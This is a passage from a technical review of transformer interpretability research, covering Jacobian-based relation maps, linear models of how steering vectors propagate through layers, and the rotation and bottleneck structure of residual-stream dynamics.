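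No linear method worked well for some relations. For naming a company's chief executive, none exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J itself answered correctly for 69 companies. The relations with the worst results tended to have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that because the set of possible names is so large, these relations may require a more complicated procedure spread over several layers.

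They also inverted the maps to change the model's answers. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they used a low-rank inverse of W to compute the change in s that should turn the final hidden state for "trumpet" into one for "guitar", then added that change to s in the real model. With the best layer and rank chosen for each relation, such edits succeeded 81 percent of the time, averaged over relations. As in Yang and colleagues' substitute-vector test, success requires only a roughly suitable direction, not an accurate prediction of the final state. That could explain why edits worked more often than predictions for almost all relations.

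Later results are mixed. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of only 0.41 for the Jacobian method on the same 47 relations. This score measures agreement with the correct answer instead of with the model's output, which may explain part of the drop.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, compared the Jacobian method with a linear classifier trained on the model's own answers. They tested both on properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, and scored each method from 0 to 1 on its agreement with the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods scored about the same on truthfulness (0.92 and 0.90), but on tense the Jacobian method scored 0.48 and the classifier 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, too, the Jacobian method came close to the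 classifier only on truthfulness. Valer and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian method misses linear structure and that its results depend heavily on β.

The comparison is not entirely fair because the two methods needed different prompts. They also measure different things. A classifier trained on thousands of sentences shows that a hidden state contains the answer in a linearly readable form, but the Jacobian is more relevant evidence of whether the later layers read it out linearly. The same distinction applies to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), which trained maps on many more examples per relation. It found that hidden states of subjects linearly encode the unembedding rows of the answers, where the Jacobian method had detected no such encoding.

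### What the matrix contributes and what the constant contributes

Results also vary widely between relations in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in OLMo 3 7B and found a faithfulness of 87.5 percent for a country's capital and 7.5 percent for a person's father. They chose the layer and β on the same subjects they used to score the map, so these figures may be slightly too high.

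They could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for", applied averaged Jacobians to its hidden state, and checked how highly the result ranked the answer that the model gives when asked about the relation. Over 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in Qwen3 8B the simple logit lens predicted faithfulness better, at 0.79. A relation tends to look linear when the subject's hidden state already makes the answer prominent.

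*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that good relation maps form once subjects and answers appear together often enough in the training text, even early in training. In OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between these co-occurrence counts and the maps' faithfulness.

For the study of task vectors, their most relevant experiment exchanged parts between maps. To make the roles of the parts clearer, they wrote the relation map as

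R(s) = average over examples of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)],

so that β scales only the difference between the new subject and the examples. (In Hernandez and colleagues' version, β leaves the constant unchanged.) This map again has the form βWs plus a constant. Rohweder and colleagues kept the constant from the capital relation and replaced βWs with the corresponding term from the largest-city relation. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The mixed map named 12 capitals correctly, just as many as the original, while the constant alone named none. For 24 athletes, exchanging the terms between "plays the sport" and "plays the position" changed the number of correct answers by at most two.

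The constant thus seems to determine which question the map answers, while the matrix seems to carry information about the subject that related questions can share. This would be consistent with adding a fixed vector being enough to select a task. However, the evidence comes from only two pairs of closely related questions, and the capital map was right for barely half of the countries to begin with.

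Christ and colleagues found overlap between relations using a different method. They trained linear maps on correct answers and applied each one to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps scored above 0.7 on a relation they had not been trained on. For example, the map for the typical gender of an occupation partly worked for the typical gender of a university degree, and vice versa. Christ and colleagues conclude that such maps extract broad properties, like gender or country, more than individual relations.

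Scoring only the first token inflates some of these results. Rohweder and colleagues point out that when the task was to name a person's university, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects. A map can reproduce that token without carrying any information about where the person studied. The same problem could affect any test of task vectors in which many answers begin with the same token.

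### A 32-dimensional model of the last token's path

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) studied a setting much closer to Yang and colleagues' experiments. On ten tasks, including SST-2, they added vectors to the last token's hidden state in GPT-2 models and asked how strongly an injection at each layer affects the output.

They hold the hidden states of all other tokens fixed, so that each block becomes a function of the last token's hidden state alone. This introduces no error because tokens in models like GPT-2 can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a change at the last token can't affect the others. Attention weights, gates and normalization can still change with the last token's hidden state, unlike in Golden's maps.

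The construction then has four steps:

1. For each layer k, average the last token's hidden states over prompts of each class, such as positive and negative reviews. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction v_k.
2. For each prompt, linearize every block around the hidden state that the prompt produces there. This gives one Jacobian A_k per block.
3. For each layer, choose 32 perpendicular directions of length 1 and make them the columns of a matrix P_k. The first is v_k. The other 31 come from following injected concept vectors forward through averaged Jacobians, so that they cover the directions into which the blocks actually move such vectors.
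4. Replace each Jacobian with the 32-by-32 matrix Ā_k = P_{k+1}ᵀ A_k P_k, which ignores everything outside the chosen directions.

The small matrices predict the gain of layer k, meaning the change in the final hidden state along the last concept direction v_L for each unit of v_k added before block k. Because v_k is the first direction in each set, the predicted gain is simply the top-left entry of the product

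Ā_{L−1} ⋯ Ā_{k+1} Ā_k.

Nettasinghe and Joseph average this entry over about 400 prompts. To measure the real gain, they run the full model on a separate set of prompts, once with 0.1 times v_k added and once with it subtracted, and compare the two final scores.

In GPT-2 Large, the predicted and measured curves agreed almost perfectly across depth, even when the gain peaked or leveled off in the middle layers instead of rising steadily toward the top. Agreement improved when the small model had more dimensions, up to a point, and was better with the specially chosen directions than with random ones.

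This is strong evidence that a few dozen directions are enough to follow a small perturbation, but only weak evidence that the layers are linear. By the chain rule, the product of the full Jacobians gives exactly the right gain for a sufficiently small injection, however nonlinear the blocks are. The experiment therefore tests whether 32 dimensions can replace all 1,280, and whether average gains carry over to new prompts.

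The correlations also don't reflect scale, so they could be perfect even if every predicted gain were three times too large. A useful comparison would be the inner product of v_k with v_L, the gain the skip connections alone would produce.

### Do larger models become more linear?

Nettasinghe and Joseph repeated the procedure with 32 dimensions in each of three sizes of GPT-2. The rank correlation in the table compares only the order of the layers by gain, while the ordinary correlation also reflects the shape of the curve. Both are averages over tasks.

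| Model | Layers | Hidden-state dimensions | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

They describe this as a scaling principle: the larger the model, the better a small linear model describes its response. The linear model worked best on the largest model even though the compression was greatest there. Thirty-two dimensions are only 2.5 percent of the largest model's hidden state, compared with 4.2 percent of the smallest one's.

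Still, three models from one 2019 family can't establish a general trend. The largest has fewer than a billion parameters, and the test leaves out the 48-layer version of GPT-2. Most of the improvement occurs between Medium and Large, and not every task improves steadily with size. The models also differ in depth, which affects the comparison because a correlation over 12 layers rests on far fewer points than one over 36. Larger models may also separate the two classes more cleanly, which would make the concept directions more accurate. Nettasinghe and Joseph mention this possibility and say they have not proved any mechanism.

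Because the test injects such small vectors, the trend would reflect how compressible the models' responses are, not how linear they are. Agreement remained high for injected vectors with lengths from 0.01 to 0.5, but even 0.5 is far shorter than a typical hidden state. Vectors strong enough to make a model perform a new task may behave differently.

### Spreading an injection over several layers

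The predicted gains also show how to produce a given effect with as little intervention as possible. Let h be the list of predicted gains and u the list of amounts injected at each layer. The total effect is approximately hᵀu, and Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy as the sum of the squared amounts. The least energy that achieves an effect Δ comes from

u = Δh / ‖h‖²,

which gives each layer an amount proportional to its gain. If two layers have gains of 3 and 1 and the target is 10, the best amounts are 3 and 1, with an energy of 10. Using only the better layer takes about 11.1, and equal amounts take 12.5.

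They tried these proportions in the real GPT-2 Large, scaling all the amounts by the same factor until the final score reached the target. The method needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task. Injecting equal amounts at all layers often took two to five times as much, and injecting only at the last layer often took at least ten times as much.

The comparison with single-layer injection exaggerates the value of the linear model. If all 36 layers had the same gain, spreading the injection evenly would cut the energy by a factor of 36 without any predictions. Equal injection at all layers is the fairer baseline. The energy reduction relative to that baseline comes from knowing which layers respond more strongly, which direct measurements of the gains could also show. The target was a score computed from the final hidden state, so lower energy does not necessarily mean better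 answers or text.

Calculating new Jacobians for every prompt takes a lot of compute, which would limit practical use. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) also linearizes each block, but around a representative path through the layers, to avoid repeating the calculation. The paper justifies this by reporting that a block's Jacobian stays similar across the hidden states the model can reach at that layer.

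If so, one set of matrices could serve many prompts, and one-prompt linearity would be closer to task-wide linearity. But the skip connection adds the identity matrix to each of these Jacobians, which makes them look alike for the same reason that it raises linearity scores. Researchers would have to subtract the identity before comparing the Jacobians to show that the blocks themselves respond similarly in different prompts.

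## What exact derivatives show across depth

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the full Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They analyzed each Jacobian with and without the identity matrix from the skip connection. They found that early blocks rotate the directions they respond to most strongly, while late blocks leave those directions roughly unrotated. This trend resembles Yang and colleagues' result, although Fernando and Guitchounts did not study task vectors.

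The inputs were hidden states from 1,000 passages of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. These Jacobians, like Hernandez and colleagues' relation maps, avoid the data shortage that affected Yang and colleagues' fitted matrix.

### Input directions and output directions

We can write any real square matrix J as

J = UΣVᵀ.

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors giving input directions, and the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors giving output directions. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. J maps each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, so the output responds most strongly to the first few input directions.

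For each layer, Fernando and Guitchounts took the 64 leading directions of each kind and computed the self-alignment

‖V₆₄ᵀU₆₄‖² / 64,

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. This is the average share of an output direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the 64 input directions. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 64/4,096 ≈ 0.016 if the two sets of directions are unrelated.

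In the polar decomposition of J, the rotation factor Q = UVᵀ sends each vᵢ to uᵢ, so a self-alignment of 0.04 means that Q turns the 64 leading directions almost entirely out of the subspace they span.

The second measure uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the factor. If a matrix J is normal, meaning JᵀJ = JJᵀ, the absolute values of its eigenvalues equal its singular values. Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal. The matrix with rows (0, 5) and (0, 0) is not. Both its eigenvalues are 0, yet it maps (0, 1) to (5, 0), which is five times as long. The eigenvalues do not reflect this growth because the matrix responds only to input along the second axis and produces output along the first.

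Non-normal growth can also last for more than one step. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives a two-by-two matrix whose eigenvalues both have magnitude 0.949, so applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector. But one application makes some vectors about five times as long, and some remain above their original length for roughly 30 steps.

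The Henrici departure, which measures how far a matrix is from normal, is

δ = √(‖J‖² − Σ|λᵢ|²) / ‖J‖,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. It is 0 for normal matrices and about 0.71 for a large matrix of random numbers.

### From turning to near-symmetry

In Llama 3.1 8B, self-alignment rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, while the Henrici departure fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The other two models showed the same trend with different values. The table gives average self-alignment for early (0–4), middle (5–19) and late (20–31) layers. For Gemma, which has 42 layers, the middle group starts at layer 8 and the late group at layer 28.

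| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The trend Yang and colleagues found also appears here, where each Jacobian covers exactly one block. Their result alone could simply reflect the larger number of blocks above an early vector.

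The OLMo rows show the effect of training by comparing the trained model with an untrained version that has the same architecture but random weights. The untrained blocks were nearly symmetric at every layer except the lowest ones. Training made all three groups of layers less symmetric, especially the middle layers. The near-symmetry of the late layers is therefore mostly left over from initialization, while the strong rotation in the middle layers is learned. This split may differ in Llama and Gemma, which have no untrained control and whose layers rotate vectors much more than trained OLMo's do.

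### Do late layers stretch vectors or let them pass?

An identity matrix and a strong stretch both have a self-alignment of 1, so a high value doesn't distinguish a layer that changes a vector's length from one that leaves the vector unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore repeated the analysis on R = J − I, the Jacobian without the skip connection, to find out what the block itself does.

In Llama, the self-alignment of R stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, so the block alone never came close to acting as a stretch. But its weight relative to the skip connection decreased with depth, as the ratio ‖R‖/‖J‖ fell from 0.963 to 0.518.

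The ratio is not a percentage share, because the squared norms add up rather than the norms themselves, and they do so only if the block's additions don't tend to point along or against the incoming vector. Under that assumption, a ratio of 0.518 means that the block adds a change with a typical length of 0.6 to a random vector of length 1, which would turn the vector by about 31 degrees. At a ratio of 0.963, the root-mean-square length of the addition would be about 3.6 times the length of the vector, although a few strongly amplified directions could account for much of that.

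Late layers mostly let a vector pass through, but each also adds a contribution in other directions that is smaller than in early layers but not negligible. Over several layers, these contributions can turn the vector considerably, so it is misleading to summarize the Jacobians as showing that late layers mainly scale.

Normalization helps explain why the block's contribution shrinks. According to the formula in *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), normalizing a hidden state h divides a small perturbation by the root mean square of h's entries and removes the part that points along h. The larger the hidden state, the smaller the perturbation that reaches the attention and feed-forward parts, while the skip connection passes it on at full size. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B grow with depth and that successive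 ones become more similar.

Normalization alone does not necessarily produce the trend, because blocks can compensate with larger weights. Jaca and colleagues found that the feed-forward sublayers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 outputs amplified perturbations more strongly toward the top of the network.

They also tracked very small random perturbations of one token's initial vector through this whole model. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, as the Jacobian predicts for small perturbations. So late layers can change a perturbation's length, but this experiment did not measure how much they also rotate it.

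### Exact for a lone token, then averaged

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for a single token in isolation, not for that token within its full text. They took the last token's hidden state from each text and passed it alone through a copy of the block. The token could then attend only to itself, which changes the attention part's Jacobian in two ways.

First, every attention head gives the token a weight of 1. In a real prompt, a head that puts 10 percent of its attention on the last token would pass on only a tenth as much of a vector added to that token. The isolated block therefore exaggerates the effect of the OV circuits, which Yang and colleagues consider the main route for task vectors.

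Second, the attention weights can't change. Jaca and colleagues split a head's response to a perturbation into the change in the content it moves and the change in its attention weights. The second part is zero if all the attention is on one token. In their model, attention was much more spread out, with an entropy between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, so real prompts involve an effect that the isolated blocks leave out. Including it could make the Jacobians either more symmetric or less symmetric.

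Fernando and Guitchounts computed self-alignment and eigenvalues on one matrix per layer, the average of the 1,000 Jacobians. Averaging leaves the identity part of the Jacobians unchanged but partly cancels the parts of R that differ between texts. If one text had the Jacobian I + R and another had I − R, their average would be I, with a self-alignment of 1, even if neither Jacobian was close to symmetric. Layers may therefore look more symmetric in the averaged matrices than they are for any single text. If late blocks' responses vary more between texts than those of early blocks, averaging could explain part of the depth trend. Computing self-alignment separately for each text would show whether it does.

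### Why low self-alignment is not rotation

The early layers of Llama reach a Henrici departure of 0.91, well above the 0.71 of a random matrix, and their largest singular value is about a million times the smallest. These measurements conflict with Fernando and Guitchounts's description of the early layers as almost pure rotators. A rotation is a normal matrix, so its Henrici departure is 0, and it preserves all lengths, so its singular values are all equal.

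Early blocks are better described as responding strongly to some directions and writing their output in others. Self-alignment covers only the 64 leading directions, which are less than 2 percent of the total. A task vector with only a small component in the leading directions might pass through an early block with little change.

High self-alignment does not rule out rotation either. Suppose a matrix turns one plane by 90 degrees, doubles lengths in it, and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. Its two leading output directions lie in the same plane as its two leading input directions, so its self-alignment, measured with two directions instead of 64, is 1 despite the rotation.

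The most direct test would be to multiply a trained task vector by each layer's Jacobian and measure the angle between the vector and the result. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Fernando and Guitchounts did this.

### Why 98 percent complex eigenvalues is unremarkable

Fernando and Guitchounts also found that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues were complex in every model and at every layer. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which repeatedly applying the matrix makes vectors spiral. A real eigenvalue corresponds to a direction along which the matrix only lengthens, shortens or reverses vectors. They concluded that transformers route information through rotation at every depth.

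However, a matrix of random real numbers also has almost only complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994), in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?*, proved that when the entries are independent and normally distributed, the expected number of real eigenvalues of an n-by-n matrix approaches

√(2n/π).

For n = 4,096 this is 51, or 1.2 percent, so about 99 percent of the eigenvalues are complex. For Gemma's 2,560 dimensions it is 40, or 1.6 percent. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same limit for matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1, so the entries don't have to be normally distributed. Adding the skip connection's identity matrix shifts each eigenvalue by 1, which doesn't change how many are real.

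If 2 percent of the eigenvalues in Llama are real, each layer has about 82 real eigenvalues. A variance formula quoted in *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) implies that the count for a random matrix of this size typically varies by only 5 or 6. Llama's Jacobians thus seem to have more real eigenvalues than random matrices, although the 2 percent comes from a rounded 98 percent.

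The number of complex eigenvalues also doesn't measure how far a matrix turns vectors. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.01i is complex but corresponds to a turn of only about half a degree per application. Self-alignment rose steeply with depth in all three models while the share of complex eigenvalues stayed about the same, so that share doesn't reflect the trend that matters for task vectors. The angles of the eigenvalues would be more informative. In the untrained OLMo, for example, the eigenvalues beyond the first layer are packed closely around 1, so these layers hardly rotate anything.

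### Seven directions out of 4,096

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives a matrix for the whole path from one layer to the top:

P = J₃₁ ⋯ J₁J₀.

To estimate how many directions this product passes on, Fernando and Guitchounts used an effective rank based on entropy, which differs from the one Whipp used for feed-forward parts. With pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², it is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

This measure equals m if m singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For the full path, it was 6.7 in Llama, 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in the trained OLMo, compared with 326 in the untrained OLMo. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a learned bottleneck, in which only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive.

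Small differences between directions are enough to create such a bottleneck if they persist across layers. If every layer amplifies one direction 10 percent more than another, the first is about 21 times as strong as the other after 32 layers, and its squared singular value is about 450 times as large.

A low effective rank doesn't mean that only the leading directions survive, because it measures only how strong the directions are relative to one another. A matrix that multiplies one direction by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of 1.06, even though it shortens no vector. A task vector outside the seven leading directions could therefore still reach the top layer with enough strength to change the answer. The product also leaves out everything that reaches the last token from other tokens, so it doesn't limit how much information the whole model can carry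 from input to output.

Fernando and Guitchounts put the drop in effective rank in OLMo at two orders of magnitude, which is about the ratio between 4,006 for a single untrained layer and 42 for the full path through the trained model. For the same full path, training lowered the effective rank from 326 to 42, a factor of about 8. The true factor could be larger because, to save computation, they kept only the 512 strongest directions when multiplying the matrices, which capped the untrained model's effective rank at 512.

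It also matters whether the product combines Jacobians from one text or Jacobians averaged over many. Fernando and Guitchounts do not specify this when they define the product, but their main result almost certainly describes averages. In a later test they explicitly used averaged Jacobians and found nearly the same effective ranks, 7.1 for Llama and 5.9 for Gemma. They also report no spread over texts for the main result, although they do for quantities computed on individual Jacobians.

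Multiplying one text's Jacobians, taken in context, gives the exact response to a small vector in that text, but multiplying averaged Jacobians does not. Ostrow and colleagues compared averaged and individual Jacobians from the middle layer to the top in four open models and found that the average had visibly different singular values. The figure of seven may therefore describe only the responses that many texts share. Golden's frozen-nonlinearity maps offer some evidence that paths for single prompts are also narrow. In Llama 3.2 3B, a related measure that compares all singular values with the largest was between 1 and 3.

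Effective rank can differ greatly depending on whether J is averaged before or after forming JᵀJ. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) defines it from the average of JᵀJ, where J now maps hidden states to logits. Suppose a direction raises a logit in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half. Its effect cancels in the average of J but counts fully in the average of JᵀJ, because squaring removes the sign. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the paper estimates an effective rank of 1,990 out of 2,304.

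The estimate is very uncertain. Sarkar and Deka inferred it from how many features of an auxiliary network passed a threshold of influence, and the upper end of their 95 percent interval, 545 to 5,130, exceeds the number of dimensions. The estimate also starts halfway up the model. Still, the lower end is far above seven, which would fit a model that uses many directions, but different ones in different texts.

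Sinii and colleagues found that vectors injected at different layers produced similar final changes. If the funnel is real for individual prompts, it could explain some of that similarity. Two random vectors typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, but about 0.4 in 7 dimensions, so a funnel this narrow would make even unrelated vectors injected at the bottom of the model end up moderately similar. Showing that task vectors converge for reasons specific to the task therefore requires comparing them with random vectors injected at the same layers.

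### Removing the non-normal part

To find out what causes the bottleneck, Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each averaged Jacobian in its Schur form,

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*.

Here Q is a complex counterpart of a rotation, and Q* is its inverse. This Q is unrelated to the Q of the polar decomposition. The diagonal matrix Λ contains the eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. If N is zero, J is normal. They multiplied N by a factor at every layer, left Λ and Q unchanged, and recomputed the effective rank of the full path.

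| Model | N removed | N unchanged | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models. Changing only the non-normal part of R had a similar effect, so the skip connection is not responsible. Replacing N with a random matrix of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The bottleneck therefore depends on the structure that N acquires in training.

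In OLMo, the non-normal part N explains nearly the whole bottleneck, because removing it brings the effective rank almost back to the untrained level. In Llama and Gemma, the effective rank stays at around 40 even without N, out of the 512 directions the calculation kept. The eigenvalues and their Schur directions therefore produce a strong bottleneck on their own in these two models, although Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the bottleneck is not a property of the eigenvalues.

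The split into Λ and N also depends on the order of the eigenvalues on the diagonal, since each order gives a different Q and N. For a single matrix, the order does not affect the effective rank after N is removed, but for a product of 32 matrices it can. The test altered only the multiplied Jacobians, not a running model, so it can't show whether the model's answers depend on the non-normal part.

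### Blocks that share directions

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, asked whether different blocks respond to the same directions. They computed Jacobians without the skip connection in more than 30 models, using complete prompts, so attention worked as it normally does. To compare the Jacobian R of one block with another block's leading directions U′ and V′, they computed

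A = U′ᵀRV′.

A is nearly diagonal when both blocks pair the same input directions with the same output directions. On the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is", Aubry and colleagues found clear diagonals for blocks 9 to 16 in the trained models, but in untrained models they found one only when they compared a block with itself. In two Pythia models, this coupling increased throughout training and became strongest between neighboring layers.

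They also summarized coupling in a single score, which accounted for 80 percent of the variation in benchmark results between models. The score is 1 − ‖A − S‖/Σσᵢ, where S is the diagonal matrix of R's K largest singular values σᵢ. If two blocks have nothing in common, A is close to zero. If the K singular values are also equal, the score is about 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 410. For the correlation, they set K to a tenth of the model's dimensions, or about 410 in a model with 4,096. A model could therefore score high even if its blocks have nothing in common, because its singular values are nearly equal or its hidden state has many dimensions, so the diagonal patterns are better evidence of coupling than the correlation.

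Fernando and Guitchounts found little coordination between neighboring layers, measured by whether a layer's leading output directions match the next layer's leading input directions. In Llama, the overlap was at chance level, and removing the skip connection raised it only to 1.2 times chance. In the trained OLMo, it reached 3.8 times chance without the skip connection, with the highest values in layers 6 to 14. This is compatible with what Aubry and colleagues found, because neighboring blocks can respond to and write to the same directions without responding to what the previous block wrote.

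A small calculation shows what this could mean for a task vector. Suppose 32 blocks all respond to a direction v and add 0.1 times its strength in a perpendicular direction u. Each block's Jacobian is then I + 0.1uvᵀ, and since vᵀu = 0, the product of all 32 is

I + 3.2uvᵀ.

A vector that starts along v ends up as v + 3.2u. It has turned by 73 degrees, although no single block turned it by more than 6 degrees.

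In their theoretical analysis, Aubry and colleagues assume instead that the input and output directions coincide (u = v). The same 32 blocks would then make the vector about 21 times as long without turning it. The low self-alignment of R in Llama is evidence against this assumption, at least for isolated tokens, and suggests that coupled blocks can turn a vector steadily even when no single block is close to a rotation.

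## Is task content turned toward the answer, or is the answer written anew?

According to Yang and colleagues, the layers above an early task vector rotate it toward the label directions. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained much smaller 12-layer transformers and found evidence of a different mechanism, in which the last few layers add the answer to the residual stream as new content. The directions representing concepts do turn together from layer to layer in these models, but not onto the answer directions. Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what counts as a rotation, since blocks can only add to the stream.

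### Concept directions turn together

Oskin trained nine models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 (768-dimensional hidden states and 125 million parameters) on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text, changing only the random seed. Four failed to become usable, so the results are averages over the other five.

To measure how the stream moves, Oskin looked for the rotation that best carries the hidden states at one layer to those at a later one, a method known as orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Let X and Y hold the earlier and later states, one per row, each measured from the average. The best rotation (or reflection) is

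R = UVᵀ, where XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

is the singular value decomposition. Oskin fitted R to about 250,000 hidden states from ordinary text, which is plenty for 768 dimensions, and then applied it to the concept directions, which had played no part in the fit.

The concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. The fitted rotation explained 0.93 of their new arrangement, while assuming they had not moved explained 0.76. A single rotation per step kept 98 to 99 percent of this fit on other inputs.

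The figure of 0.76 follows from the 29-degree turn, since the squared cosine of 29 degrees is 0.76. By the same conversion, 0.93 means a typical direction still ends up about 15 degrees from where the shared rotation would put it.

"No movement" is also an easy baseline to beat. Any square matrix A is the sum of a symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (A − Aᵀ)/2. When a layer adds Ah to a hidden state h and A is small, the symmetric part stretches the stream and the antisymmetric part rotates it. In a random matrix, the two parts are nearly equal in size. If the layers' linear responses were random matrices just large enough to turn directions by 29 degrees, and the hidden states varied equally in all directions, the best rotation would already explain about 0.88. The trained layers turn concept directions more uniformly than that, but they beat 0.88 by much less than they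 beat the no-movement baseline of 0.76.

Oskin also measured the antisymmetric part of the matrix that best predicts a layer's update from its input. Its norm was 0.675 to 0.687 of the whole matrix's norm, slightly below the 0.706 of a random matrix. A layer that only rotated the stream by 29 degrees would reach about 0.97. But these norms count all 768 directions equally, so they are a weak guide to the directions that represent concepts.

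### An answer that arrives by addition

A rotation of 29 degrees per layer could in principle align content with the answer directions within a few layers. Oskin tested this by converting each block's attention and feed-forward outputs to logits and measuring their angle to the model's final logits. Attention outputs stayed between 75 and 96 degrees from the final logits at all 12 layers. Feed-forward outputs were at similar angles through most of the model, then moved to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

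For 84 percent of tokens, the prediction settles between layers 8 and 11. Over this span, the best rotation explained only 0.38 of the change in the hidden states. About 64 percent of the resulting state was perpendicular to the rotated earlier state, and the norm grew by a factor of 1.74, which a rotation cannot cause. As a control, Oskin inserted a fixed rotation between two layers, and the method scored it 1.00, as expected.

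The 64 percent figure for perpendicular content is stronger evidence than the rotation's score of 0.38, because growth in the states' length can't produce perpendicular content on its own. Growth does lower the rotation's score, even if the states otherwise keep their arrangement, because the fit allows no change in length.

A transition can also score low even when it contains a rotation. In a later experiment, Oskin built a fixed quarter turn into the middle of the network and trained models with it from the start. The transition that contained this turn still scored only about 0.38, with new content making up the rest. Low scores are therefore not enough to establish Oskin's conclusion that ordinary models perform no rotation at any depth.

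The results for other parts of the model were similar. Over layers 1 to 6, the best rotation explained 0.33 of the change, and 81 percent of the resulting state was new. Oskin also fitted a separate rotation for each of 44 token types to look for any that rotated cleanly. The strongest candidates, mostly function words and punctuation, averaged 0.20, and the best single case reached 0.50.

Oskin then traced the logit of the predicted token to the outputs that add up to it. The last few feed-forward layers supplied almost all of it, with about a third coming from the final one. Attention and the token's initial vector contributed almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that OV circuits carry much of a task vector's effect, but the results are compatible if attention heads mainly prepare content that later feed-forward layers convert into answer words, because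 Oskin's breakdown counts only the last step.

For the same reason, the breakdown would look the same if late blocks were turning earlier content. A block can turn a vector only by writing a new component and canceling part of the old one, and the resulting gain in the logit counts as the block's own contribution. To tell whether a block has turned earlier content, we need to know what the block's output depends on and whether the old content is still in the residual stream.

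An experiment with early exit, where a model stops partway and predicts from an intermediate layer, suggests that late layers both turn existing content toward the answer and write new content. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) fitted several maps from a middle layer to the coordinates that the unembedding uses. Predictions from a full matrix had an acceptance rate of 0.638, so a linear map could already convert much of the information about the answer. Adding a small neural network to the matrix raised the rate only to 0.645. The paper concludes that the predictions were limited by missing information rather than by an inflexible map, which is what we would expect if later layers contribute something new. The conversion also required suppressing some directions selectively, which a rotation with one overall scaling factor can't do.

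Oskin proposed that models keep intermediate content away from the answer directions because attention averages values over many tokens, which would blur predictions if the values pointed toward answer words. Rotating the values 10 degrees toward the prediction raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated value instead of an average, the ratio fell to 1.05. If larger models work the same way, averaging would be a reason for an early task vector not to resemble an answer word.

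### Single concepts and other meanings of "rotation"

Concept directions change greatly with depth in larger models as well. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked 17 concepts, including negation, sentiment and deception, in 29 models. Henry defined a concept's direction at each layer as the difference between the average hidden states of sentences that express the concept and sentences that don't, using about 250 such pairs per concept.

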